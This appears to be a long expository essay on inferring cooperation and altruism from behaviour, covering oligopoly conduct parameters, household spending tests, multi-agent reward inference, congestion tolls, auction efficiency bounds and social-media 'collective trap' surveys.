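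The inference also depends on what the drivers believe. If the cooperative drivers thought the vans were full of passengers, they would count the vans' delay too, and their share on road B would fall to 0.40. An observer who didn't know of this belief would conclude the drivers were selfish.

### Competition or a cartel?

Economists face the same problem when they try to find out whether firms are competing. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, describes an industry's behaviour by a single number λ, which economists now call the conduct parameter:

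P + λQP′(Q) = marginal cost.

Here Q is the industry's output, P is the price and P′(Q) is the rate at which the price changes as output rises. Perfectly competitive firms ignore their effect on the price, so λ = 0. A cartel takes the whole effect into account, so λ = 1. For n firms in Cournot's model, λ = 1/n.

An observer who knew the marginal cost could calculate λ from the price and the demand curve, but outsiders rarely know the marginal cost. Suppose the price is 20 − Q and the industry sells 8 units at a price of 12. The industry could be competitive with a marginal cost of 4 + Q, or it could be a cartel with a constant marginal cost of 4. The table shows how each would respond to a change in demand.

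| Demand | Competitive industry | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| P = 20 − Q | 8 units at 12 | 8 units at 12 |
| P = 26 − Q | 11 units at 15 | 11 units at 15 |
| P = 28 − 2Q | 8 units at 12 | 6 units at 16 |

In the second row, buyers are willing to pay 6 more for every unit, perhaps because their incomes have risen. An observer can't tell the two industries apart from parallel shifts like this, however many occur. In the third row, the demand curve has become steeper but still passes through the original price and output. A competitive industry keeps its price and output the same, because the price still equals its marginal cost. A cartel cuts its output, because selling less now raises the price more. Bresnahan suggests that a change in the price of a substitute product might rotate demand in this way.

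The rotation changes how much firms affect each other but not the price at the original output. The empty vans instead change each driver's own delay but not the delay that the driver causes to others. Either kind of change can let an observer tell selfish play from cooperation.

Lau extended Bresnahan's analysis to more general demand curves, also in 1982, but *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2026) shows that his result was wrong. It proves that conduct remains ambiguous only if everything that moves demand changes just the slope of the demand curve or just its intercept, and even then there is an exception. When demand rotates, an observer could explain a competitive industry's behaviour as a cartel's only by supposing that its costs changed at the same moment. The theorem rules this out by assuming that whatever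 rotates demand does not affect costs.

The conduct parameter can also represent how much firms care about each other's profits, in an interpretation that Matsumura and Otani mention. If each of n identical Cournot firms facing linear demand gives every rival's profit a weight κ, then

λ = (1 + (n − 1)κ)/n.

With two firms, λ is 1/2 if they are selfish and 1 if κ = 1. If κ = −1, each firm wants to hurt the other as much as it wants to help itself, so λ is 0 and the industry looks perfectly competitive. Customers benefit from this spite and lose when the firms cooperate.

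Corts objected in 1999 that the estimate can be wrong if firms are playing a longer game than the model allows. Selfish firms may keep prices at the cartel level because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. The estimated λ need not be 1, even though the outcome is the same as a cartel's. As Matsumura and Otani note, the objection is weaker if we assume that firms choose afresh in each period, but that assumption rules out one of the main ways in which selfish firms cooperate.

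Economists can also compare two specific models of behaviour without estimating λ. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) does this for American car makers in the 1950s. It holds the assumptions about costs and demand fixed and changes only the assumed behaviour, from collusion to Nash equilibrium. Collusion fits 1954 and 1956 better, while Nash equilibrium fits 1955, which suggests a one-year price war. The comparison required assumptions about costs, although the result held up in tests against alternative specifications.

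### Do couples cooperate?

Suppose two partners share a home and its heating, which costs 3 an hour. Selfish partners stop buying heating once neither values another hour at more than 3, while cooperative partners stop once their two values add up to 3. If they stop after six hours, they may be selfish, with one partner valuing a seventh hour at 3, or cooperative, with each valuing it at 1.50. As in the example of the two roads, an observer who assumes cooperation infers individual preferences half as strong from the same behaviour.

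Household economists usually count a couple as cooperative if its spending is Pareto efficient. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) used Canadian spending surveys to test whether households behave like a single person. If they do, their responses to prices should be symmetric. For example, after compensation for lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of food should change clothing purchases by as much as an equal rise in the price of clothing changes food purchases. The data rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. Efficient couples can violate symmetry, but their matrix of price responses must differ from a symmetric one by a matrix of rank one. The data did not reject this condition.

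Selfish couples could have passed the same test. In *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption* (2010), Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock point out that Lechene and Preston's corresponding condition for selfish couples is looser. It allows a difference of higher rank, depending on how many goods the couple share, so any data that satisfy the condition for cooperation also satisfy the one for selfishness.

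Cherchye and colleagues therefore developed a pair of tests that can favour either selfishness or cooperation as an explanation of a couple's spending. Both assume that people who buy one basket of goods when they could have afforded another like the first at least as much, and that their later choices should not contradict this. The test for cooperation checks whether the price of every shared good can be divided between the partners so that each partner's choices are consistent. The test for selfishness checks whether the couple's spending could be a Nash equilibrium, in which each partner takes the other's purchases as given. A couple can pass either test without passing the other. On data from a Russian household survey, the two tests were about equally good at detecting random spending.

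The answer can still be inconclusive. *Enlarging the collective model of household behaviour* allows for degrees of cooperation between the two extremes, and shows that one set of spending data can be consistent with a wide range of them, including both extremes. In *Noncooperative Household Consumption with Caring*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock measure how cooperative partners are by how much they care about each other. They also prove that their model is equivalent to one in which the partners do not care about each other but money passes between them, so either caring or transfers could explain the same spending.

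### Learning altruism weights

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the problem to games over time. Each agent i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which covers what it wants for itself, and an altruism weight wᵢ. In a group of n agents, its full reward is

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (wᵢ/(n − 1)) Σₖ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where the sum is over the other agents. The weight applies to the others' average reward, so an agent with wᵢ = 1 cares as much about that average as about its own reward. A selfish agent has a weight of 0 and a spiteful one has a negative weight. If every weight is n − 1, all the agents maximise the group's total, and if every weight is −1, the game is zero-sum.

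The method compares how the same agents behave around different people. Suppose someone burns garden waste while living beside one neighbour but takes it to the dump once a neighbour with asthma moves in. A selfish person who had no reason to fear retaliation would burn it in both cases. The observer also has to know that the new neighbour minds smoke, but may be able to infer this if the neighbour goes indoors whenever somebody lights a fire.

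Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this for agents in a quantal response equilibrium with a known level of noise. Their result requires only one more agent than the game has places. In a two-player game, for example, Ann, Ben and Cara can play in all three pairs, so each has two partners. If the partners behave differently enough, the observer can determine every altruism weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant.

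Other agents' behaviour affects how the state changes after each of Ann's actions, so a new partner gives her a new environment. Cao and colleagues showed that, for a single agent, an observer who sees behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. Villin and Dimitrakakis put the transition probabilities that Ann faces with Ben and with Cara into one matrix. For the two environments to differ enough, this matrix must have rank 2S − 1, the highest possible, where S is the number of states.

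To see why this determines the weights, suppose the observer overestimates how much Ann cares about others. Changing her intrinsic reward can't make up for the mistake, because the change needed when she is with Ben differs from the change needed when she is with Cara. Assuming smaller rewards for Ben and Cara can't make up for it either, because their own behaviour already determines those rewards.

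Bergerault and colleagues get similar information by having a leader vary its own policy. Changing partners achieves this without an experimenter, but nobody can choose policies that are sure to be informative. The rank condition is also difficult to check from imperfect data, so Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods that start with a prior belief about the rewards and weights and update it using all the groups:

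- The direct reward posterior (DRP) computes the noisy equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and weights, then checks how likely it is to produce the observed actions.
- The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) first estimates how each group behaves, then favours rewards and weights under which that behaviour is close to an equilibrium.

PORP can measure closeness to equilibrium in two ways. The first is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone, including its bonus for randomness. The second, the policy stability gap, compares each agent's action probabilities with those of a noisy best response to the others. The second is easier to compute because it does not require finding the best change of policy.

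### How accurate are the estimates?

The main test used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which gave four possible groups of three. The total amount of data was the same whether it came from one group or all four. An error of 1 corresponds to random guessing.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
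| PORP with the policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP with gains from deviating | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Watching several groups instead of one cut the error by a factor of almost 15 with the policy stability gap. DRP improved much less, because it already did well with one group. One group can therefore contain most of the information needed, at least in these games and with these priors, and much of PORP's improvement comes from how it uses the data. But DRP was less reliable in a second set of games with four players, and it took about 16 times as long to run in the main test.

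Two older methods, MAMQL and MA-AIRL, were adapted to include altruism weights but limited to one group. Their errors were 0.855 and 3.313 respectively, even though both were given the true noise level.

The errors are scaled mean squared errors, so 0.024 is larger than it looks. The true weights ranged from −5 to 5. If a random guess is drawn uniformly from that range, an error of 0.024 means estimates are typically off by about 0.6, and 0.352 means about 2.4. An error of 0.6 is small compared with the full range, but it can make a selfish agent look moderately altruistic.

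A second test used a simulated kitchen in which two of three chefs work each shift. The first chef wants to deliver soup, the second wants to cook and deliver it, and the third wants to cook it. All three are slightly spiteful, with weights between −0.25 and 0, and they can obstruct each other by blocking the cooking pot. After learning from their behaviour, an AI replaced one of the first two chefs. It maximised the inferred reward of the chef it replaced plus a chosen weight times the inferred reward of its partner. The partner pursued only their own true reward.

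When the AI used rewards that PORP had learned from all three pairs, its partner did almost as well as with an AI that knew the true rewards. This held for chosen weights on the partner's reward from −8 to 8, although all the demonstrations came from spiteful chefs. With rewards from MAMQL, raising the weight did not help the partner and sometimes made things worse. Giving more weight to someone's reward helps only if that reward is right, and an AI that has mistaken a chef's spite for a personal preference may promote something the chef doesn't want. When PORP learned without different groups, its average error in the partner's payoff rose from 0.025 to 0.330, compared with 0.450 for MAMQL.

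These tests favoured the methods, because the simulated agents played noisy equilibria and had rewards of the form the methods assumed. The longer version of the paper, *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also varies the priors and the noise. Inference was hardest when agents acted very randomly or almost deterministically. When the prior on rewards was nearly uniform, estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses, even though the agents appeared in several groups.

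### What the altruism model assumes

In this model, an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. Ann therefore can't affect Ben's reward in the current step, and her altruism changes her behaviour only if she can lead him to better or worse states later. If rewards have this form and two neighbours choose only once whether to burn their waste, each will make the same choice whether altruistic, selfish or spiteful.

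Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this is not restrictive, because the state can include any interaction. For instance, a fire could lead to a smoky state that the other neighbour dislikes. But the rank condition may then fail. The neighbours' game would need five states, one in which they choose and four for the possible outcomes, so the matrix would need rank 9. Each outcome state adds at most 1 to the rank, because nothing the neighbours do there changes what happens next. The state in which they choose adds at most 2, one for each action. The rank is therefore at most 6, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem suits games in which agents can keep influencing what happens next, such as the random games in the tests.

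Another assumption is that all agents are equally noisy. Suppose Ben gives Ann's reward a weight of 1, but Ann chooses twice as consistently as he does because she is more careful. A learner watching them as a pair would infer from her consistency that her rewards are twice as large as they are. It would then conclude that Ben gives them a weight of only 1/2. The assumption of equal noise supplies the common scale needed to compare payoffs between people.

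Learning the noise level from the data does not remove this problem. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers rewards and noise together in zero-sum games, but it has to fix the overall size of the rewards in advance. A mistake in that size can affect altruism weights if people differ in how carefully they choose. If the noise is the same for everyone, the weights are unaffected because the mistake changes all the rewards in the same proportion.

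The model also has each agent weigh all the others equally, so it cannot represent a chef who gets on with one colleague and resents another. It assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, but the drivers who thought the vans were full did not. Finally, it assumes that actions depend only on the current state. If two selfish chefs help each other because each would stop if the other did, and the state does not record who helped last time, the learner may mistake their bargain for altruism.

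### More than one noisy equilibrium

Villin and Dimitrakakis state that a quantal response equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, is unique for any given rewards. They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), which proves this only for a class of competitive games in which the players' payoffs, suitably weighted, always add up to zero. Many other games have more than one quantal response equilibrium.

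The fruit-naming game is a counterexample. If each player names apple with probability p, the equilibrium condition is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1)/τ,

where τ is the level of noise. Tossing a coin, with p = 1/2, is always a solution. It is the only one if τ is at least 1/2, but below that level there are two more. At τ = 1/4, for example, both players may name apple about 98 per cent of the time, or banana about 98 per cent of the time. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that a tiny change in noise can make equilibria appear or disappear like this.

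Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras proved in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) that enough noise guarantees a unique equilibrium in any game. But the amount of noise this guarantee requires grows with the number of agents, according to *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024). *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) shows that even a game with a single Nash equilibrium can have three noisy equilibria, for some combinations of the two players' noise levels.

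*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995), which introduced the concept, proved a different kind of uniqueness. As the noise shrinks to zero, the model selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. This gives a rule for choosing between Nash equilibria, but it does not imply that there is only one quantal response equilibrium at each level of noise.

Villin and Dimitrakakis ran their tests with a lot of noise, setting τ to 10 or 20 with intrinsic rewards between 0 and 1. At τ = 10, an action that earns 1 more immediately and has no other effect is only about 10 per cent more likely than the alternative. That much noise makes a game less likely to have several equilibria, but people who have firmly settled on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, act much less randomly.

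All these results use logit noise. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that if the observer can choose the distribution of mistakes more freely, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any finite game. Even if Ted and Jack stayed silent nine times out of ten, they could be selfish players whose mistakes usually favour silence. A good fit is therefore evidence of selfishness only if the observer has an independent reason to believe the model of mistakes.

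The theorem about altruism weights holds even when a game has several equilibria, because its proof assumes only that the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. DRP can fail in such games because it has to predict which equilibrium the candidate rewards lead to. If the fruit-naming players settle on banana and DRP computes the equilibrium with apple, each observed choice has a probability of about 2 per cent under the true rewards, so DRP is likely to reject those rewards. PORP with the policy stability gap avoids this error because it checks only whether the observed choices are noisy best responses to each other.

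## How can learned rewards be used to improve on the equilibrium?

An authority can use a learned reward to predict what agents will do after a change, such as widening a road. It can also use the reward to work out which joint behaviour would be best for the group, or to change the agents' incentives so that this behaviour becomes an equilibrium. Predicting selfish behaviour, or steering agents towards an outcome that has already been chosen, requires knowing only their incentives. Choosing the best outcome also requires knowing the non-strategic terms, which behaviour usually does not reveal.

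Knowing the social optimum is not enough to reach it, because agents will leave an optimum that is not an equilibrium. In the two-road network, for instance, drivers gain by ignoring a lottery that sends a quarter of them down road B. If everyone obeys the lottery, the average cost is 7/8. Drivers who ignore it and take road B have a lower cost than this as long as they make up less than a quarter of all drivers. Carmona and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in a class of mean-field games where agents dislike crowds. Below it, the disobedient agents free ride on the others' obedience.

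A small temptation to defect can also lead to a large loss. In the population version of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose cooperating reduces an agent's own reward by only 0.01 instead of 1. A lone defector then gains 0.01, but if everyone defects, each agent is 3.99 worse off than if everyone cooperated. A fine slightly above 0.01 would keep everyone cooperating, so nobody would have to pay it.

### Tolls that make the optimum an equilibrium

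On the two roads, the authority can charge each driver on road B for the delay they cause to others. At the optimum, where x = 1/4, one more driver on road B adds 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 to the others' total travel time. With a toll of 1/2, measured in hours, drivers fill road B until

2x + 1/2 = 1,

which gives x = 1/4. Economists call this a marginal-cost toll. To charge it in money, the authority also needs to know what an hour is worth to the drivers, and their choices between untolled roads don't show this.

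Including the toll, every driver still has a cost of 1, so any gain comes from the revenue. A quarter of the drivers pay 1/2, which raises 1/8 per driver across the whole population. If the authority returns this money in equal shares, everyone's cost falls to 7/8, but if it wastes the money, no driver is better off.

The toll could also vary with traffic. A toll of 2x always equals the externality, so drivers compare 1 with 4x and again choose x = 1/4. But if road A's travel time falls to 1/2, a fixed toll of 1/2 empties road B and leaves the average travel time at 1/2, the same as without a toll. The varying toll puts an eighth of the drivers on road B, which is the new optimum, with an average travel time of 15/32.

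The same rule works in larger networks. If every road has a toll equal to its externality at the current level of traffic, the function that selfish drivers minimise becomes the total travel time.

### What would a mistaken learner charge?

Suppose a population-level learner has inferred a delay of x on road B instead of 2x. The effect depends on how the authority uses this estimate.

| How the authority uses the wrong delay | Toll on road B | Share on road B | Average travel time |
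|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that drivers already cooperate | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Assumes selfish drivers, varying toll | x | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| Assumes selfish drivers, fixed toll | 1/2 | 1/4 | 7/8 |

The fixed toll is correct even though the estimate of the delay is wrong. If road B costs θx, a planner adds drivers to it until the marginal social cost, 2θx, equals 1, so the externality at the optimum, θx, is 1/2 whatever θ is. The authority would expect half of the drivers to stay on road B, but only a quarter would.

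A mistake about how delay grows with traffic changes the fixed toll. If the delay on road B is x⁴, the right toll is 4/5. An authority that believed the delay was proportional to traffic would still charge 1/2, and about 84 per cent of drivers would take road B. The average travel time would be about 0.58, compared with 1 without a toll and 0.465 at the optimum. This toll, though much too low, would therefore achieve nearly four-fifths of the possible reduction in travel time.

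A non-strategic term can make the toll harmful. If every driver bears an extra cost kx whichever road they take, the right toll is (1 + k)/2, which is 0 when k = −1 and 1 when k = 1. A learner that cannot detect the term charges 1/2 in both cases. When k = −1, this toll does harm, but traffic still responds exactly as the learner predicted, so the response does not reveal the mistake.

### Estimating the loss in Boston

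Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, inferred delays from real traffic data and then proposed remedies. They had the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012, along with the roads' capacities. They used a traffic model to convert the speeds into flows, and assumed that these flows were an equilibrium.

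They also assumed that the travel time on every road has the form

t(x) = t₀ f(x/m),

where t₀ is the travel time when the road is empty, m is its capacity and f is an unknown function that all roads share. They used inverse variational inequalities to find the f that brings the observed flows closest to an equilibrium. For this step they used a network of interstate highways with 8 junctions and 24 links. They then estimated how many people were travelling between each pair of places, and adjusted the estimates to bring the predicted equilibrium closer to the observed flows. With the delays and the demand in hand, they could calculate a planner's routes.

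On a standard test network based on Anaheim, where the true f is 1 + 0.15z⁴, the method recovered f closely when it could use polynomials of degree 4 or more. This checks the calculation but not whether Boston's drivers were in equilibrium.

For the evening rush hour in April 2012, the estimated price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three networks, the largest of which had 74 junctions and 258 links. If that figure is right, a planner could cut total travel time by about a third. The estimate for students in Singapore was much lower, at 1.11 to 1.22.

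There are reasons to doubt this estimate. Zhang and colleagues divided the total travel time of the observed flows by that of the optimal flows in the fitted model, so any mismatch between the data and the model affects the ratio. If the model underestimated the number of trips, for instance, the optimal flows would look better partly because they carried fewer people. On the middle-sized network, the ratio was above 2.2 on some days. With the standard delay formula of degree 4, selfish routing can make total travel time at most 2.15 times the optimum in any network, so either delays rose more steeply than that formula allows or the observed flows were not an equilibrium of the model.

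A quiet Sunday, 15 April, provides another check, because travel times on all the roads were close to those on empty roads. In those conditions, selfish drivers take the shortest routes, and a planner can hardly improve on that. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the planner's routes reduced costs more consistently across the region on that day than on a busy Wednesday. Any sizeable saving on such a quiet day must come from the mismatch.

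The inferred f also varied with the time of day and the month, and was more sensitive to traffic during rush hour. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to congestion, seasonal travel patterns and errors. But f is supposed to describe how roads respond to traffic, and drivers' habits should not affect that.

An earlier paper on Boston with the same main title, *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007), used a preset delay formula whose parameters came from traffic data. It calculated flows from Harvard Square to Boston Common for different volumes of traffic. This approach finds the delays without assuming that observed drivers are in equilibrium, but it still depends on the formula being right for each road.

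Zhang and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to send connected automated vehicles along the planner's routes. In the two-road network, this would achieve nothing unless the planner controlled more than half of the vehicles, because even if it sent all the vehicles it controlled down road A, the selfish drivers would fill road B to its usual level. The planner could reach the optimum only if it controlled at least three-quarters of the traffic.

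Navigation apps could also recommend routes by their marginal cost, treating road B as if it took 4x. This works only if drivers follow the recommendations, but at the optimum, a driver on road A who checked the actual travel times would see that road B is half an hour faster.

The last remedy is to improve the roads where it would help most. But Zhang and colleagues rank roads by how much a small improvement would lower Beckmann's function, rather than by how much it would lower total travel time. In the earlier example of two routes to the coast, opening the shortcut lowers Beckmann's function from 5/4 to 1 but makes everyone's trip slower. An authority should therefore check the effect on total travel time before building anything.

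### Partial tolls and compromises

An authority may not be able to introduce the full toll at once. Carmona and colleagues consider charging agents only part of the externality. If F(x, m) is the cost of being at x when the population's distribution is m, and e(x, m) is the externality of being there, an agent pays

F(x, m) + λe(x, m),

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agents play the original game. At λ = 1, under conditions that make the planner's solution unique, selfish agents behave exactly as the planner would want. On the two roads, drivers fill road B until 2x(1 + λ) = 1.

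| λ | Toll paid on road B | Share on road B | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0.920 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.875 |

Charging every driver a quarter of the externality achieves almost two-thirds of the possible gain, whereas a lottery achieves nothing once a third of the drivers ignore it.

Carmona and colleagues prove that when agents dislike crowds, as the paper defines it, raising λ never raises the average cost, excluding the charge. For some convex costs, they also prove that behaviour changes continuously with λ, so an authority could phase in the charge without causing sudden changes in behaviour. They do not prove this continuity for games with several equilibria, where a small change in the charge might move the population to a different one.

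They also distinguish matching the planner's cost from matching the planner's behaviour. An authority could reduce every driver's cost to 7/8 by paying each driver 1/8, but the drivers would still split evenly between the roads and waste as much time as before.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MESOB*, leave the agents' rewards unchanged and search for a policy with high welfare and low exploitability, the average amount an agent could gain by deviating alone. The user chooses how much weight to give each goal. As the weight on exploitability comes to dominate, the method approaches the equilibrium with the highest welfare. In the stag hunt, that would mean choosing stag over hare. As the weight on welfare comes to dominate, the method approaches the social optimum with the lowest exploitability.

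On the two roads, a lottery that sends 40 per cent of the drivers down road B is one such compromise. The average travel time is 0.92 hours, and a driver who ignores the lottery saves 0.12 hours (about seven minutes), compared with 0.375 hours at the optimum. The compromise is still not an equilibrium, so an authority that recommends it relies on drivers to forgo that saving.

Guo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, designed the method to recommend bids to advertisers. In their simulated auctions, five advertisers compete to show an advertisement, and the welfare measure combines shoppers' clicks, advertisers' return on their spending and the publisher's revenue. Moving from the equilibrium to the welfare optimum raised this measure about as much as a 5 per cent rise in each of its three parts would, but the publisher did better and the advertisers did worse. The simulation assumes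 that advertisers follow the recommendations, although at the welfare optimum they could earn more by bidding differently.

### Searching for better incentives

In a complicated system, there may be no simple formula for the right toll. Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, search for good tolls by simulation. Their method chooses a set of tolls or subsidies, lets simulated selfish agents learn until they settle into an equilibrium, and measures how good the result is for the designer. Because each simulation is slow, the method uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next trial using the results of all the earlier ones. Their theory covers games with a potential function.

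In a version of the Braess network, the method learned to put a toll on the shortcut. With the travel times in the example above, a half-hour toll would be enough to make every driver avoid the shortcut, and trips would again take an hour and a half. On part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads, the method took no more than 150 rounds to find three roads to toll, and the agents' total payoff rose significantly. In another test, it changed the rewards of 2,000 agents so that they spread out almost exactly as the designer wanted.

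The designer in the traffic tests wanted to spread traffic evenly over a chosen set of roads. An even spread is optimal in the Braess network, but in the two-road network it is the selfish equilibrium, so a designer with this goal would charge nothing there. The method finds incentives for whatever goal the designer sets, even a poor one.

Mguni and colleagues assume that the designer knows the agents' own rewards or has a good approximation. A learned reward could serve as that approximation, but its errors would carry over into the simulation. If the simulated drivers dislike delays less than real drivers do, tolls that work in the simulation may have a different effect on the road.

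A search like this has to start again for each new game. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) instead trains a neural network to design incentives for a whole class of games. The network takes a description of a problem and produces a game. A second network, which builds on earlier work by Marris and others, predicts the equilibrium of that game. Because the second network is differentiable, the designer can calculate how a small change in the payoffs would change the equilibrium, and use this to train the first network. The tasks include writing contracts for teams and finding payoffs that produce a given equilibrium. For each kind of task, one network handles games with two to sixteen actions per player.

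The method uses correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate through a signal. Nash equilibria are unsuitable because there may be several, and they can appear or vanish as payoffs change. The set of correlated equilibria is convex, so exactly one of them is the most random, and the method can select it. If the method also allows players a small gain from deviating, the selected equilibrium does not jump as payoffs change.

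Real players may not settle on the predicted equilibrium. In the fruit-naming game, the most random equilibrium has each player choose a fruit by tossing a coin. A designer who relied on this prediction might pay the players to name the same fruit when they had already agreed on apples.

### Reaching a target without knowing the delays

An authority that already knows what traffic pattern it wants does not need learned rewards. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) assumes that the authority can set tolls, see where traffic settles, and try again. This is easy with two roads. To get a quarter of the drivers on road B, the authority raises the toll on that road until a quarter remain. A toll of 1/4 leaves 3/8 of the drivers on road B, and a toll of 1/2 reaches the target.

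In a large network, changing one toll shifts traffic on many roads, so the authority needs to search more systematically. The method starts with a region that contains every possible combination of delays and tolls, and tests a combination near its centre. If traffic misses the target, the resulting traffic pattern shows which side of a dividing plane the true combination lies on, and the method discards the other side. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The tolls produce the target exactly when delays are linear, and approximately when delays are more general.

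The method works even though the trials may never reveal the delays. If a network has only one road, for example, everyone uses it however slow it is, so testing tolls can't reveal how long the trip takes, but no toll is needed there either.

Trials on real roads would be slow, because traffic has to settle after each change. Even for parallel roads with linear delays, the number of trials needed grows at least in proportion to the number of roads.

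The authority also needs a way to choose the target. Bhaskar and colleagues mention goals such as less traffic near hospitals and schools. If the goal is to minimise travel time, the authority could time trips under each toll and keep the toll with the lowest average, but this method does not work for costs it cannot measure.

The tolls would also change the routes of drivers who do not need them. Suppose that road B costs only x and that drivers already count the delay they cause to others as fully as their own. They fill road B until 2x plus the toll equals 1, exactly as selfish drivers do when it costs 2x, so the authority sees the same response in both cases, whatever the toll. If it sets a toll to put a quarter of the drivers on road B, it will succeed, but the average travel time will rise from 3/4 to 13/16.

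### Measuring efficiency from bids

Sometimes the question is only how much there is to gain. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Someone who values the item at v and bids b has an expected payoff of

(v − b)G(b),

where G(b) is the probability that b beats the other bids. Economists usually assume that each bid maximises this payoff, which implies that

v = b + G(b)/G′(b).

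An observer can get G from the data, and so can calculate the value behind each bid and compare the auction's welfare with the optimum. Suppose two bidders' bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. Then G(b) = 2b, and each bidder's value is twice their bid. The item always goes to the bidder who values it most, so the auction is efficient.

This calculation assumes that each value has a single best bid and that higher values go with higher bids. Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015) point out in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* that these assumptions become harder to defend in more complicated auctions. They instead bound efficiency directly from the bids, without first inferring anyone's value.

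A simple argument shows how this is possible when bidders' values are independent. Let u(v) be the best expected payoff that someone with value v could get against the observed bids, and let R be the average winning bid. The observer can calculate both from the bids. Now let s be the lowest value of

(u(v) + R)/v

over all possible v. If a bidder with value v should have won, their expected payoff in equilibrium is u(v), which is at least sv − R. Averaging over auctions, the bidders' payoffs add up to at least s times the optimal welfare, minus R. The seller receives R, so total welfare is at least s times the optimum.

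In the example, u(v) is v²/2 for values up to 1, and R is 1/3. This gives s ≈ 0.82, so the bids imply that welfare is at least 82 per cent of the optimum. The true figure is 100 per cent, but the bound is still better than the guarantee available without data. *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) proves that when values are independent, an equilibrium always achieves at least 74.3 per cent of the optimum. The worst example known at the time achieved about 87 per cent.

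The bound is also more robust to imperfect behaviour. If bidders fall short of their best payoffs, the guaranteed welfare drops by no more than their total average shortfall. Calculating values from bids is more prone to error, because it depends on the slope of G, which is hard to estimate from limited data.

Both approaches count only the welfare of the bidders and the seller. If the item is a plot of land for a factory, the auction can be fully efficient by this measure and still be bad for the people who live next door.

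## What does collective behaviour show about what people value?

Many AI systems infer what people want from their behaviour. For instance, a recommender system may treat a student's daily visits to TikTok as evidence that the student values TikTok. But the visits could be a best response to the habits of other students, and all the students might be better off if nobody used the app.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

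In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Students first answered assuming that other students would carry on as usual. They then answered assuming that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate in exchange for money. Finally, each student chose whether all the participants would deactivate or none would.

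The payment rule gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a selected student would receive it only if it was at least as high as the amount they had asked for. Exaggerating could lose them a good offer but could not raise it. In the third question, students who wanted everyone to leave had to show how large a payment they would give up to make that happen.

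| Average answer of current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if the others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The negative amounts mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. Students who did not use the platforms would pay more, on average $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

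The researchers also asked whether students would prefer a world without the platform. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 57 per cent of all respondents said yes for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram. Among users, the shares were 33 and 57 per cent. Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out.

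### Which question do usage data answer?

Let u(1) be the value to a student of using the platform while others use it, and u(0) the value of staying off it while others use it. Both are measured against a campus where nobody uses it. The payment needed to leave alone is u(1) − u(0), and the payment needed for everyone to leave is u(1). For the average TikTok user,

u(1) = −24 and u(1) − u(0) = 55, so u(0) = −79.

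The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody used the app, but would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. For Instagram, the corresponding losses are $6 and $53.

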